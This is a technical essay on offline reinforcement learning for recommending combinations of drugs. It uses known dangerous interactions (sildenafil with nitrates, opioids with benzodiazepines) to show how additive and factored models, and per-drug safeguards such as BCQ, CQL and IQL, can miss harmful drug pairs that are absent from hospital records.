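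Much of the danger of taking cerivastatin with the fibrate gemfibrozil comes from higher blood levels of cerivastatin. Relias Media's *Statins, Rhabdomyolysis, and the FDA* reports that the combination raised those levels by 500%.

A dataset that records only "statin" as the sub-action can hide this interaction, because it mixes cerivastatin with drugs that may be much safer to combine with a fibrate. For three other statins, the rate was 0.44 alone and 5.98 with a fibrate, compared with an additive prediction of 3.26. The confidence interval for the combination runs from 0.72 to 216, which is too wide to tell whether the effects are additive.

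Nitrates treat chest pain by raising the level of a signalling molecule called cGMP, which widens blood vessels. Sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, is a PDE5 inhibitor, which means it slows the breakdown of cGMP. *Future perspectives for PDE5 inhibitors* explains that patients who take both can build up so much cGMP that their blood pressure drops dangerously. In healthy men, a nitrate tablet lowers systolic pressure about four times as much after sildenafil as after a placebo. Sildenafil's effect is roughly additive with that of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that works by a different mechanism. The independence assumption can therefore hold when sildenafil is combined with one drug and fail when it is combined with another.

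Because doctors know that combining sildenafil with nitrates is dangerous, trials contain little evidence of the danger. *Safety of sildenafil citrate* pooled 67 trials in which 8,691 men took sildenafil. Only 16 of them also took nitrates, and none reported low blood pressure. Zero cases in 16 men is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.

Larger databases do not settle the question. I.M. Matters' *PDE5 inhibitors didn't increase cardiovascular events in men on nitrates* (2022) describes a Danish study of men with heart disease, 42,073 of whom had continuing nitrate prescriptions. Among the men on nitrates, PDE5 inhibitor prescriptions rose from 0.9 per 100 men per year in 2000 to 19.5 in 2018. The study found no significant increase in cardiovascular events among men who took both drugs. The researchers suggest that patients may have taken the nitrate in the morning and the PDE5 inhibitor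 in the evening, when much of the nitrate had left the body.

Two drugs may be safe when given at different times but dangerous when given at the same time, and prescription records would show both drugs in either case. A policy trained on those records could learn that the pair is safe and then give both drugs at the same time. An audit would find thousands of examples of the pair, but perhaps very few in which the drugs were given at the same time.

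A Swedish study described in *New pharmacological agents and novel cardiovascular pharmacotherapy strategies in 2024* found a different result. Among men who had had a heart attack or a procedure to open a blocked artery, those who received both drugs had a 39% higher death rate. But few of the events occurred within 28 days of the men collecting the PDE5 inhibitor, so a sudden drop in blood pressure is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The men who received both drugs may also have differed in other ways.

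An additive model can learn a low value for sildenafil in patients already taking a nitrate if the state includes current medication and the data include some patients who received sildenafil while on nitrates. When the policy chooses both drugs in the same decision, the model cannot make sildenafil's value depend on whether the nitrate is also chosen.

Opioids relieve pain, and benzodiazepines treat anxiety and help sedate patients. Both can suppress breathing. When twelve healthy volunteers received the opioid fentanyl and the benzodiazepine midazolam together, six stopped breathing for at least 15 seconds. Neither drug alone had this effect at the same dose, so an additive model of the risk would have predicted no such cases.

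Unlike the previous pair, opioids and benzodiazepines often appear together in the records. *Predictors of Incident Benzodiazepine Co-prescription Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* reports that about one in four patients on long-term opioids also receives a benzodiazepine. *Exposure-Response Association Between Concurrent Opioid and Benzodiazepine Use and Risk* (Hernandez, He and colleagues, 2018) used data from Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. It associated the combination with five times the risk of opioid overdose in the first 90 days and 1.87 times the risk over the next 90 days.

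The size of the effect is open to dispute. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* criticises a similar analysis, by Sun and colleagues, for relying on doctors' diagnoses of overdose. A doctor who knows that a confused patient takes both drugs may be more likely to diagnose an overdose. The volunteers' results don't have this weakness, but they concern doses used for sedation, not long-term prescriptions.

If the reward includes the harm, an additive policy trained on so many records of the pair might make the opposite mistake and withhold a drug that would be useful on its own. But if the reward counts only pain relief and survival to discharge, an overdose at home a month later does not affect it, and the combination can look like a success.

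Combining spironolactone with an ACE inhibitor helps some patients and endangers others. Both drugs treat heart failure, but both also reduce how much potassium the kidneys remove, and too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart. In the RALES trial, where most patients were already taking an ACE inhibitor, spironolactone reduced deaths by 30%. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports that severe potassium excess occurred in 2% of patients on spironolactone and 1% of those on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant.

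After the trial was published in 1999, doctors began to prescribe spironolactone much more widely. Canadian hospital admissions for high potassium more than doubled, as did in-hospital deaths from it, according to *Hyperkalemia*. In a US study cited by *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, 31% of the patients who received spironolactone did not meet the trial's criteria, because their kidney function was too poor or their potassium was already too high. *Spironolactone Plus Full-Dose ACE Inhibition in Patients with Idiopathic Membranous Nephropathy* describes 25 patients who developed life-threatening potassium levels while taking spironolactone with an ACE inhibitor, 12 of whom showed signs of dehydration or other fluid loss.

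A policy trained only on patients like those in RALES could make the same mistake. Its training data would include many records of the combination, nearly all with good results, but none from patients with failing kidneys. A flat model would be as prone to this mistake as an additive one, because the data lack those patient states.

### How far medical knowledge protects

Tang and colleagues themselves warn that if the independence assumption rests on "inaccurate or incomplete domain knowledge", the policy may generalise wrongly and recommend drug combinations with harmful side effects. They advise designers to work closely with clinicians and to add safeguards, such as the filter against rare combinations that they used in their sepsis experiment.

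They also point out that many drug interactions are known and predictable. A pharmacist could warn against combining nitrates and sildenafil without looking at any patient records. But Relias Media describes the 500% rise in cerivastatin's blood concentration when taken with gemfibrozil as a later discovery, and a designer who relied on what doctors knew before then might well have treated the two drugs as independent.

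## Testing for interactions and choosing a model that can represent them

Patient records can reveal an interaction that pharmacologists have missed, but only if some patients received the combination. For two drugs, the interaction in a given state is

I = Q(both) − Q(A alone) − Q(B alone) + Q(neither)

To estimate the interaction, an analyst averages the outcomes of similar patients in each of the four groups. If outcomes have a standard deviation of σ and the groups contain n₁ to n₄ patients, the standard error is σ · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄), so the smallest group adds the most to it. In the earlier survival example, σ was 48 points. With 300 patients in each of three groups and 10 on both drugs, the standard error is 16 points, and an estimated interaction of −20 could easily be due to chance. Even with unlimited records for the other three groups, an analyst needs about 45 patients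 on both drugs for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size at the 5% significance level.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Ten drugs form 45 pairs, so a test at the 5% level would flag about two of them even if no drugs interacted. Drugs in a pair that isn't flagged may still interact. An estimate of zero with a standard error of 16 is compatible with anything from −31 to +31, so the analyst should report that range.

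These averages reflect the doctors' later decisions. If the new policy would treat patients differently afterwards, the interaction in its Q-function may differ. Confounding by indication can also distort any of the four averages.

If nobody received both drugs, the interaction is *not identified*, meaning that different values of it fit the records equally well. *Stable but Hidden* (Sevi and Laulainen, 2026) proves this by adding the term λ · x_A · x_B to any model that fits the data, where x_A and x_B are the two doses. The term is zero whenever either dose is zero, so the predictions for every patient on record stay the same for any value of λ, and more records of the same kind would not identify the interaction.

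Suppose a learner knows the exact effect of each drug alone, but knows only that their interaction is either −20 or +20 points. No method can guarantee a typical error below 20 points, and an additive model achieves that limit by guessing zero. This supports using an additive model if the interaction is as likely to help as to harm. But when doctors have deliberately avoided a pair, a harmful interaction is more likely, and zero is no longer a neutral guess.

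Training several models and checking whether they agree does not solve the problem. Twenty additive networks with different starting values would all estimate the value of the missing pair in the earlier example at about 80, although its true value was 60. Sevi and Laulainen studied pairs of chemical elements that appeared separately in the training data but never together. Disagreement among their models did not predict which pairs the models would get wrong.

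### When related combinations help

A missing combination is easier to predict if the data contain others like it. To measure how much easier, Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026), in *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions*, held back some combinations, trained neural networks to generate outcomes for given conditions, and compared the predicted interactions with the true ones. They split each predicted interaction into a part that matched the true interaction and a part unrelated to it.

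| Combinations held back | Related data in training | Share of the interaction recovered | Unrelated part, relative to the true interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses of two drugs given to yeast | Other doses of the same pair, on all sides | 98% | 0.18 |
| Pairs of genes activated in cells | Each gene in other pairs | 66% | 0.80 |
| Pairs of genes activated in cells | No other pairs with these genes | 41% | 0.86 |

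In the last row, the total error was slightly larger than if the model had predicted no interaction. A gap in the middle of a dose grid is therefore much less worrying than a missing combination of two drugs that doctors either give or withhold, because on-off treatments have no intermediate doses.

The edges of a dose grid are harder to judge. In a simulator of light passing through skin, Gijsen and colleagues held back two opposite corners of a grid, equally far from the training data. The network recovered nearly all of the interaction in one corner and 31% in the other, where the physical relationship changed near a boundary. When they removed the interaction from the simulator, the networks still predicted some interaction.

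Good overall accuracy can hide such failures. In the skin simulator, the interaction accounted for only 0.3% of the response, measured by squared size, so a network could miss it entirely and still look accurate. In the gene data, the overall error kept falling until about 50,000 training steps, but the interaction error began to rise after about 30,000. Stopping training at the lowest overall error would therefore have produced a network that was already getting worse at interactions.

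A designer can run a similar test on hospital records by removing every record of a combination that doctors use, training the model, and comparing its prediction for that combination with the real outcomes. This is a fair test for combinations that are missing by chance, but a weaker one for combinations that doctors deliberately avoid, because the ones they use are probably safer.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, seem at first to contradict the impossibility proof, since they recover interactions from data in which only one factor is active at a time. Their method assumes that the doses and the random variation between cases add together before passing through a curve. The simplest version is

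Y = g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise)

Under this assumption, an unusually sensitive patient on one drug responds like a typical patient on two. The spread of outcomes among patients on single drugs then shows the shape of the curve g further out, where the combined doses would fall. The noise must also always push the outcome in the same direction. They report that the method successfully predicted unseen combinations in tests that included drug screens.

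The two results are compatible because the assumption excludes the added term λ · x_A · x_B. If a toxic reaction occurs only when both drugs are present, with no detectable sign in patients who take only one, this method would miss it too. Data on single drugs could not show that the assumption had failed.

### Evidence from outside the records

A designer can use pharmacists' interaction databases to check every drug pair that a policy might recommend, but the databases often differ. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared the ratings of 107 interactions involving drugs that prevent blood clots. The share rated "major" was 61% in Micromedex, 22% in Drugs.com and 16% in Lexicomp. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* attributes such differences to different rules for including interactions, different sources and a lack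 of laboratory data.

Agreement between databases can also be less informative than it looks. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* found that Drugs.com and WebMD gave the same rating to 77% of 19,652 drug pairs, but for about nine out of ten of those, neither listed an interaction. Of the roughly 5,900 pairs for which at least one database listed an interaction, they agreed on the severity of only 24%. A pair may also have no listed interaction because nobody has studied it. A database is therefore more useful for ruling out dangerous pairs than for certifying safe ones, and its severity ratings cannot be converted directly into values for a Q-function.

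Pharmacology can give a reason to expect an interaction, but its definition of independence differs from the additive one. Under Bliss independence, a common standard described by Gijsen and colleagues, two drugs act independently if the fraction unaffected by both equals the product of the fractions unaffected by each. Suppose a patient has a 40% risk of death and each of two drugs halves it. If the drugs are independent in the Bliss sense, the risk is 20% with either drug alone and 10% with both. If survival is worth 100 points, the expected values are 60 with neither drug, 80 with either one and 90 with both. An additive model would predict 100 for the pair, so the interaction in value is −10. A designer who reads that two drugs "do not interact" therefore needs to check which scale the claim refers to.

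A *factorial trial* randomly assigns patients to neither treatment, one of them, or both, and so fills the missing cell directly. With σ at 48 points, detecting an interaction of 20 points with 80% probability takes about 720 patients in four equal groups, four times as many as detecting an average treatment effect of that size. Detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 11,600.

Patients in a trial do not always take their assigned treatment. According to *When does IV identification not restrict outcomes?* (2024), the usual analysis, which compares patients by assignment, gives no information about the interaction in those who did not follow their assignment. A large trial is also hard to justify if the pair may be dangerous. Small supervised studies, such as the one that gave fentanyl and midazolam to twelve volunteers, are more realistic, but they measure short-term effects on the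 body rather than survival.

Mechanistic simulators, which calculate a patient's response from equations for the body's processes, can produce a value for any combination, but that value depends on how the designers wrote the equations. In the skin simulator, Gijsen and colleagues could reduce the interaction from full strength to zero without changing the average effect of either factor. A simulator that reproduces the average effect of each drug could therefore still be wrong about their combined effect.

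### Assumptions weaker than independence

Between the additive model, which has no interactions, and the flat model, which allows all of them, a designer can choose to include only some. One option is to add a term for each pair of sub-actions:

Q(s, a) = Σ qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + Σ qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ)

Tavakoli, Fatemi and Kormushev (2020), in *Learning to Represent Action Values as a Hypergraph on the Action Vertices*, built networks of this kind, with optional terms for triples and larger groups. Allowing larger groups reduces bias but increases variance, because the model has more numbers to learn:

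| Terms included | Independent values per state, 10 binary drugs | Independent values per state, 20 binary drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Single drugs (additive) | 11 | 21 |
| Singles and pairs | 56 | 211 |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 176 | 1,351 |
| All combinations (full) | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

In the ten-drug hospital with 20,000 decisions, about 200 records include any given pair, alone or with other drugs. A five-drug combination contains ten pairs, so a pairwise model can estimate its value from the records for each pair, even if nobody received all five drugs. The estimate is right if there are no interactions among three or more of the drugs.

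A pair term would also correct the additive model's earlier mistake with the 100 records of a harmful pair. The term depends only on patients who received both drugs, so it can fit the difference between their outcomes and the additive model's prediction. If no patients received both drugs, the term has no training data and usually stays near its starting value of about zero, so the pairwise model gives the same answer as the additive one.

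When Tavakoli and colleagues predicted rewards in small artificial problems with three sub-actions, including larger groups of sub-actions in the model always made the final predictions more accurate. Their version of Q-learning also did better than a standard one on most of 29 Atari games. The program could try out actions in these tests, so the results do not show how well the method handles combinations missing from the data. Pair terms make the best combination harder to find, because the program can no longer choose each sub-action separately.

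If the designer knows which treatments interact, it may be enough to group those together. Suppose three of ten drugs may interact with one another, two others may interact with each other, and the remaining five act alone. A model that adds together a full table for each group has 16 independent values per state, instead of the 1,024 in a single table for all ten drugs. It still needs records of the combinations within each group.

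Lee and colleagues give causal conditions under which values learned for separate groups can represent the whole Q-function without bias. Besides the one described earlier, that each group must directly change its own part of the patient's state, the method has three requirements:

- The recorded state must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.
- Every change that a treatment causes must also have some chance of happening without it. The method uses that chance to reweight the records.
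- Decisions about one group at a time must lead to the same range of states as decisions about all groups together.

In the practical version, the program learns a model of how the patient's state changes when it acts on one group, and uses the model to generate artificial records. It trains a separate value for each group on these records, then trains another network on the original data to combine the values. If the model is wrong, the artificial records will be wrong too.

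In the earlier sepsis test, fluid and vasopressor each formed a group. Survival was worth 100 points and death −100. The doctors' decisions had an average value of 87.75, which corresponds to about 94% survival. The grouped method outperformed the flat and additive methods at comparable effective sample sizes on every grid Lee and colleagues show. But importance sampling cannot be used to estimate the outcomes of treatments that no similar patient received.

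*Synthetic Combinations* takes a different approach, using similarities between patients as well as between treatments. Agarwal, Agarwal and Vijaykumar (2024), in *Synthetic Combinations*, write each patient's expected outcome as a sum of coefficients, one for each subset of the treatments. For two drugs, with x = 1 for a drug that the patient receives and x = −1 for one that the patient does not,

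outcome = α₀ + α_A · x_A + α_B · x_B + α_AB · x_A · x_B

The method assumes that most coefficients are zero for each patient, and that each patient's coefficients are a weighted sum of a few other patients' coefficients. It first finds "donor" patients whose outcomes were observed under many different combinations. It estimates each donor's coefficients with the Lasso, a regression method that sets many of them to zero, and uses them to predict the donor's outcomes under all the other combinations. It then represents each remaining patient as a weighted mixture of donors.

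Suppose two donors have the outcomes below, and a new patient has never received both drugs:

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor 1 | 55 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| Donor 2 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| New patient | 52.5 | 65 | 67.5 | ? |

An equal mixture of the donors matches all three of the new patient's known outcomes, so the method predicts 75 for the two drugs together, while an additive model would predict 80. The information about the interaction comes from the donors, who received both drugs.

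The identification condition is that each donor's recorded combinations vary enough to determine all of that donor's nonzero coefficients, and that the donors vary enough for mixtures of them to represent everyone else. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which patients belong to r types, each with at most s nonzero coefficients. If researchers choose somewhat more than r donors at random and give them all somewhat more than s randomly chosen combinations, the condition holds with high probability, provided that no type is too rare.

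For 1,000 patients, 20 drugs and five nonzero coefficients per patient, the number of observations needed grows with 1,000 + 5² × 20 = 1,500, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of types. For standard matrix completion, which uses only the similarity between patients, the 1,500 becomes 1,000 + 2²⁰, which is more than a million.

Assuming that most coefficients are zero does not by itself determine the outcome of an unobserved pair. If the only observed outcomes are 55 for neither drug, 70 for A alone and 65 for B alone, a model with α_AB = 0 predicts 80 for the pair, one with α_B = 0 predicts 60, and one with α_A = 0 predicts 50. All three models fit the data perfectly and have the same number of nonzero coefficients.

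The method also requires several outcomes per donor under different combinations. People who rate films provide these. Agarwal and colleagues found that their method predicted film ratings better than the Lasso or matrix completion alone. Patients with a chronic disease might also provide several outcomes, but survival in intensive care is observed only once. The method also assumes that treatment choices depend only on the patient's lasting coefficients. A doctor who changes the drugs because the patient got worse overnight would probably violate this assumption.

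In *Structured Learning of Compositional Sequential Interventions*, Yu, Koukorinis and colleagues (2024) combine similar ideas for treatments given one after another. They break the effect of a sequence into modules and state which data are sufficient to predict the effect of a new sequence.

### Models that learn whole combinations

Another option is to assume nothing about which treatments interact and let a network learn about whole combinations. BraVE, the method that handled the pits in the maze best, does this with a tree in which each point is a complete combination. The root is a default, such as giving no drugs, and each branch changes one sub-action. Landers and colleagues remove every branch that leads only to combinations missing from the data.

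At each point, the network estimates the value of the combination there and the best value available along each branch. In an example with three on-off sub-actions, the default has a value of 8, and the estimates for its three branches are 11, 4 and −1. The program follows the first branch and reaches the combination of the first two sub-actions, which has a value of 16. The estimate for adding the third is 1, so the program stops there. With D sub-actions, it goes down at most D levels instead of comparing every combination.

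To train the network, the program takes a record and calculates a target from the next state:

target = λ · [ r + γ · Q(s′, â′) ] − ‖â′ − a′‖

Here â′ is the combination that the tree search chooses in the next state, a′ is the recorded one, and λ sets the balance between value and similarity. The last term is the distance between the two combinations. The program moves the value of the recorded combination toward this target, then updates the branch estimates one level at a time up to the root, passing on the highest value found so far. When it makes a decision after training, it can follow several promising branches at once, which reduces the risk of choosing the wrong branch early.

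The tree includes any combination that appears somewhere in the data, even if no patient in a similar state received it. The distance term discourages unusual choices, but a combination can be close to a recorded one and still be dangerous. The sub-actions also have a fixed order in the tree, and Landers and colleagues note that a poor order can reduce performance.

*Autoregressive policies* also choose sub-actions in a fixed order, and the probability of each choice depends on the ones before it:

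π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × π_D(a_D | s, a₁, …, a_{D−1})

Such a policy can learn to give drug B only when it has not already chosen drug A. In principle it can represent any pattern of combinations, but the order in which it chooses sub-actions is usually arbitrary. In *SAINT*, Landers, Killian and colleagues (2026) argue that learning suffers when this order does not match how the sub-actions depend on one another.

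SAINT is a policy network that doesn't require the sub-actions to be ordered. It represents each sub-action as a list of numbers and adjusts the lists to the patient's state. An *attention* layer then updates each list with a learned weighted average of information from all the others. A small separate network turns each list into probabilities for that sub-action's choices.

Landers and colleagues compared the three kinds of policy offline on five simulated robots with 6 to 38 sub-actions. SAINT averaged 720, the autoregressive policy averaged 620, and a *factored* policy, which chooses each sub-action independently, averaged 633. The autoregressive policy can represent dependence between sub-actions, but that was evidently not enough for it to outperform the factored policy.

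SPIN, a later method by the same group, trains a network in two stages. The first uses the recorded states and combinations but not the rewards. SPIN hides some of the sub-actions in a record and trains the network to predict them from the state and the remaining sub-actions. On hospital data, the network would learn which drugs doctors prescribe together. In the second stage, SPIN freezes most of the network and trains small parts of it to favour combinations that led to good results.

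Landers and colleagues tested SPIN on four simulated robots with datasets of different quality. All the policies learned with the same offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning. The table gives average returns:

| Data | Factored | Autoregressive | SAINT | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 342 | 335 | 343 | 345 |
| Partly trained and expert | 725 | 717 | 733 | 753 |
| Random, partly trained and expert | 388 | 396 | 439 | 499 |
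| Expert only | 778 | 770 | 773 | 779 |

SPIN scored 29% higher than the factored policy on the most mixed data, but the difference was negligible on expert data. Nearly every combination in expert data is good, so learning the usual setting of each joint is probably enough. Mixed data also contain many poor combinations, and a policy has to avoid putting together parts of different combinations. Hospital records come mainly from experts, but doctors may treat similar patients differently, so it is hard to tell whether the records would be more like the expert data or the mixed data.

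These robots are also only a mild test of interactions. In the BraVE paper, Landers and colleagues describe tasks of this kind as ones where the sub-actions need coordination but a program can learn them independently. SPIN was faster, however, taking a total of 223 minutes to reach 95% of the factored policy's final score on all the tasks, compared with 558 minutes for the factored policy itself.

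To check whether the first stage had taught the network how joints move together, the SPIN paper tested how well it predicted the settings of a simulated dog's 38 joints. The network predicted 90% of the individual settings correctly and got all 38 right in 4.5% of cases, compared with the 1.8% expected if its errors were independent. The paper takes this difference as evidence of learned coordination. But an untrained network got 76.6% of the settings right and all 38 right in 0.10% of cases, about 25 times the rate expected from independent errors. The difference is therefore weak evidence of learned coordination, and may arise because some states are easier to predict than others. The higher scores on mixed data are a better argument for SPIN.

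### Being able to represent an interaction is not knowing it

All these models can learn that two drugs are harmful together if the data contain enough patients who received both. If nobody did, what happens to the pair depends on how the model works:

| Model | What happens to a pair that nobody received |
|---|---|
| Flat | Its value is whatever training on other combinations produces |
| Additive | Its value is the sum of the two drugs' separate effects |
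| Pairwise | As in the additive model, plus a term with no training data |
| BraVE | The tree leaves it out |
| Autoregressive | Its probability is usually low, but depends on extrapolation |
| SAINT and SPIN | The policy may still choose it, since it draws the sub-actions separately once it has the state |

BraVE is the most cautious of these, but it would also leave out a helpful pair that nobody had tried yet. Landers and colleagues name generalising to combinations outside the tree as a remaining challenge for BraVE, and they say that SPIN also depends on the dataset's coverage.

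### Choosing between the models

The choice depends on how many patients received each combination and on what is known about the treatments.

| What the designer has | Suitable model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Few patients per combination, and medical reasons to expect small or reinforcing interactions | Additive | A harmful pair looks beneficial |
| Enough patients on every pair that the policy may use, but few on larger combinations | Pairwise | Three drugs interact in a way that no pair reveals |
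| Good knowledge of which treatments interact, and records of their combinations | Grouped | Treatments in different groups also interact |
| Many patients on every combination, in each type of state | Full | Values for the rarer combinations are unreliable |

The number of patients needed depends on the size of the interaction. In the earlier two-drug calculation, the full model needed about 23 patients per combination for a 20-point interaction and about 370 for a 5-point one. Those patients must be in similar states, so even a large database may be too small for the full model.

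The 5 × 5 sepsis grid has only two sub-actions, so a pairwise model can represent the same values as a full one. The common combinations have thousands of records, but the rarest may have fewer than a hundred. A reasonable compromise is to include the interaction terms but penalise large ones, so the model departs from additivity only where the records support it. For a combination with no records, the penalised model gives the additive estimate. Whichever model is used, the designer should keep the policy from choosing that combination unless trials or pharmacology can supply the missing evidence.

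## Restricting the policy to combinations the data support

To keep a policy from choosing combinations that no similar patient received, most methods remove rarely used treatments from the options, lower their estimated values, or train only on treatments in the records. Each method can be applied to whole combinations or to each drug separately, but checking drugs separately can allow a pair that nobody has received.

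### Removing rarely used treatments

Batch-constrained Q-learning starts by fitting a model G(a | s) that predicts the doctors' choices and so estimates the behaviour policy. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the version for discrete actions. The policy takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) among those that satisfy

G(a | s) / max over â of G(â | s) > τ

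The threshold τ, between 0 and 1, sets how common an action must be, relative to the doctors' most common choice, to pass the filter. At τ = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1 it imitates the most common choice. The filter also applies to the maximum in the training target, so an excluded action cannot inflate the values of earlier decisions.

In the sepsis state that Ji and colleagues examined, doctors gave the usual treatment 161 times and the recommended one 6 times. The ratio is 0.037, so a threshold of 0.3 would have excluded the recommended treatment. That treatment would have needed at least 49 records to pass.

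Fujimoto and colleagues tested the filter on Atari games, using 10 million steps recorded from one partly trained program. Most of the other offline methods did worse than that program, while the filtered method matched or beat a version of it without random moves. But Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the test didn't involve a large set of combinations.

The threshold depends only on proportions, not on the number of records. In the ten-drug hospital, where doctors give each drug in 10% of decisions, any given pair is only 1.2% as common as giving nothing. A threshold of 0.1 excludes every pair, although each has about 86 records, and it would still do so if the database were a hundred times larger. The threshold can also allow combinations that have no records, which is more dangerous. Suppose a state has 27 recorded decisions and the model spreads its probability evenly over 100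 combinations. All 100 pass the threshold, although at least 73 have no records in that state. Requiring a minimum number of patients as well would prevent this.

### Lowering the values of poorly supported treatments

Conservative Q-learning leaves every action available but changes how the program learns their values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. For one record with action a, the program minimises

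α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ · [ Q(s, a) − target ]²

The sum runs over all actions a′. Its logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty lowers the highest values and raises the value of the recorded action. The weight α sets how pessimistic the estimates are.

If the program stores its values in a table, setting the derivative to zero shows how far each value moves from its target:

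Q(s, a) = target − α · [ m(a | s) / π_b(a | s) − 1 ]

Here m(a | s) is exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions in state s, so it is close to 1 for an action that looks much better than the rest. Suppose m is 50% for some action. Its value falls by α if doctors choose it 25% of the time, and by 49α if they choose it 1% of the time. If they never choose it, the formula has no finite answer, and the value keeps falling for as long as training continues.

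Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy as a whole is no higher than its true value. The guarantee does not hold for each action individually, and the penalty can raise the estimated values of common treatments above their true values. To simplify the proof, they also assume that every action has some records in every state, an assumption that unobserved combinations violate.

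A neural network can't lower one value without changing others, and an additive model is even more constrained. It computes the value of giving both drugs from its outputs for "A given" and "B given", so lowering either output also lowers the value of a treatment that patients did receive.

Another form of pessimism uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained from different starting points. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a version that subtracts a multiple of the variance of the networks' estimates from their average. Other versions take the lowest estimate. Suppose five flat networks estimate the value of an unobserved pair at 35, 45, 60, 75 and 85. The lowest, 35, is well below the 70 for drug A alone, so the policy avoids the pair. But additive networks would all estimate about 80, so even their lowest estimate would exceed 70.

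### Learning only from recorded treatments

Implicit Q-learning never asks for the value of an unrecorded action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum over all actions with a value V(s), which the program fits to the recorded actions by minimising

w · [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ]², with w = η if Q(s, a) > V(s) and w = 1 − η otherwise

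If η is 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the doctors' choices. A larger η gives more weight to the better choices, so V(s) moves towards the best of them. Statisticians call the result an *expectile*. (Papers usually write τ instead of η, but τ is easy to confuse with the threshold above.) The training target for the previous decision is then r + γ · V(s′).

In the earlier two-drug example, the recorded treatments had values of 55, 70 and 65, and the network wrongly valued the missing pair at 85. V does not depend on the 85. If the three recorded treatments are equally common, V is 63.3 for η = 0.5, 68.2 for η = 0.9 and 69.8 for η = 0.99. With η = 0.99 and γ = 0.99, the target for the previous decision is 69.1, close to the correct 69.3, whereas ordinary Q-learning would use 84.15.

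A rare treatment has little influence on V. If only 1% of the patients received drug A alone and the rest were split evenly between the other two options, V for η = 0.9 drops to 64.1. This gives some protection against flukes, but it also means that V barely reflects a good treatment if doctors seldom use it. If the few patients who received a rare treatment all happened to survive, its Q-value is too high, and this method does not correct that.

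The program learns a policy by imitating the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(β · [Q(s, a) − V(s)]). Actions whose Q(s, a) exceeds V(s) count for more, and a higher β strengthens this preference. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore never evaluate unrecorded actions during training. The finished policy may still choose them, depending on how it puts a combination together.

### Checking drugs or checking combinations

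Suppose half of the patients in a given state received only drug A and the other half received only drug B. A separate model for each drug estimates a 50% chance that doctors give it. Giving and withholding each drug are equally common, so every choice passes a per-drug filter, whatever the threshold. A policy that draws each choice separately then gives both drugs with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

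| Combination | Share of records | Share if the policy draws each drug separately | Per-drug filter | Combination filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 25% | Allows | Blocks |
| A alone | 50% | 25% | Allows | Allows |
| B alone | 50% | 25% | Allows | Allows |
| Both | 0% | 25% | Allows | Blocks |

Half of this policy's decisions are combinations that no patient in that state received, and a quarter of patients get no treatment. The problem arises only when similar patients received different drugs. If the recorded state showed which patients needed A and which needed B, the per-drug probabilities would be close to 0 or 1, and both filters would work.

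With more drugs, a per-drug filter can block every combination the doctors used and allow only one they never used. Suppose every patient receives exactly one of ten drugs, each equally often. Doctors then give any one drug in 10% of cases and withhold it in 90%, a ratio of 0.11. A per-drug filter with a threshold of 0.3 therefore blocks every drug. The only combination left is no drugs, which no patient received.

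Beeson and colleagues apply all three kinds of safeguard in this per-part way. Their version of batch-constrained Q-learning fits a separate model πᵢ of the recorded choices for each of the N sub-actions and uses the target

r + (γ / N) · Σ max over allowed aᵢ of Uᵢ(s′, aᵢ)

where Uᵢ is the value of a sub-action, and aᵢ is allowed if πᵢ(aᵢ | s′) is at least τ times the probability of the most common choice for that sub-action. Their conservative version lowers the values of rare sub-actions, and their implicit version chooses each sub-action from its own value and its own probability. None of the three penalises an unseen combination of common parts.

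That was a reasonable choice for the simulated robots, where the methods usually did better than imitation. The exception was the batch-constrained version, which did poorly on data that mixed random, mediocre and expert behaviour. This may be because random behaviour makes almost every joint setting common enough to be allowed.

The policy networks SAINT and SPIN let information pass between sub-actions, but they too draw the final choices separately. Landers and colleagues write the SPIN policy as

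π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s, z₁) × … × π_N(a_N | s, z_N)

where zᵢ is the network's summary for sub-action i. The summaries depend on the state but not on the choices the policy has just drawn. For SAINT, Landers and colleagues argue that this involves no loss of modelling capacity. If the policy settles on one combination in each state, they are right, because the network can learn to give A and withhold B. But it can't alternate between A alone and B alone. A product of two probabilities is zero only if one of them is zero, so the policy can rule out the pair only by never giving one of the drugs.

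Weighted imitation reduces the problem but does not remove it. If drug A has better results and the weights raise its probability to 90%, with 10% for B, a policy that samples each drug independently still gives both drugs 9% of the time. Taking the most likely choice for each drug would correctly give A alone here, but this method can fail in other cases. Suppose a third of patients received A with B, a third B with C, and a third A with C. Each drug then has a probability of two thirds, so the method gives all three drugs to everyone.

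Continuous doses have a similar problem. The method in *B3C* keeps each part of an action close to the recorded one by penalising the squared difference. If half the patients received a full dose of A and the other half a full dose of B, the penalty is smallest at half a dose of each.

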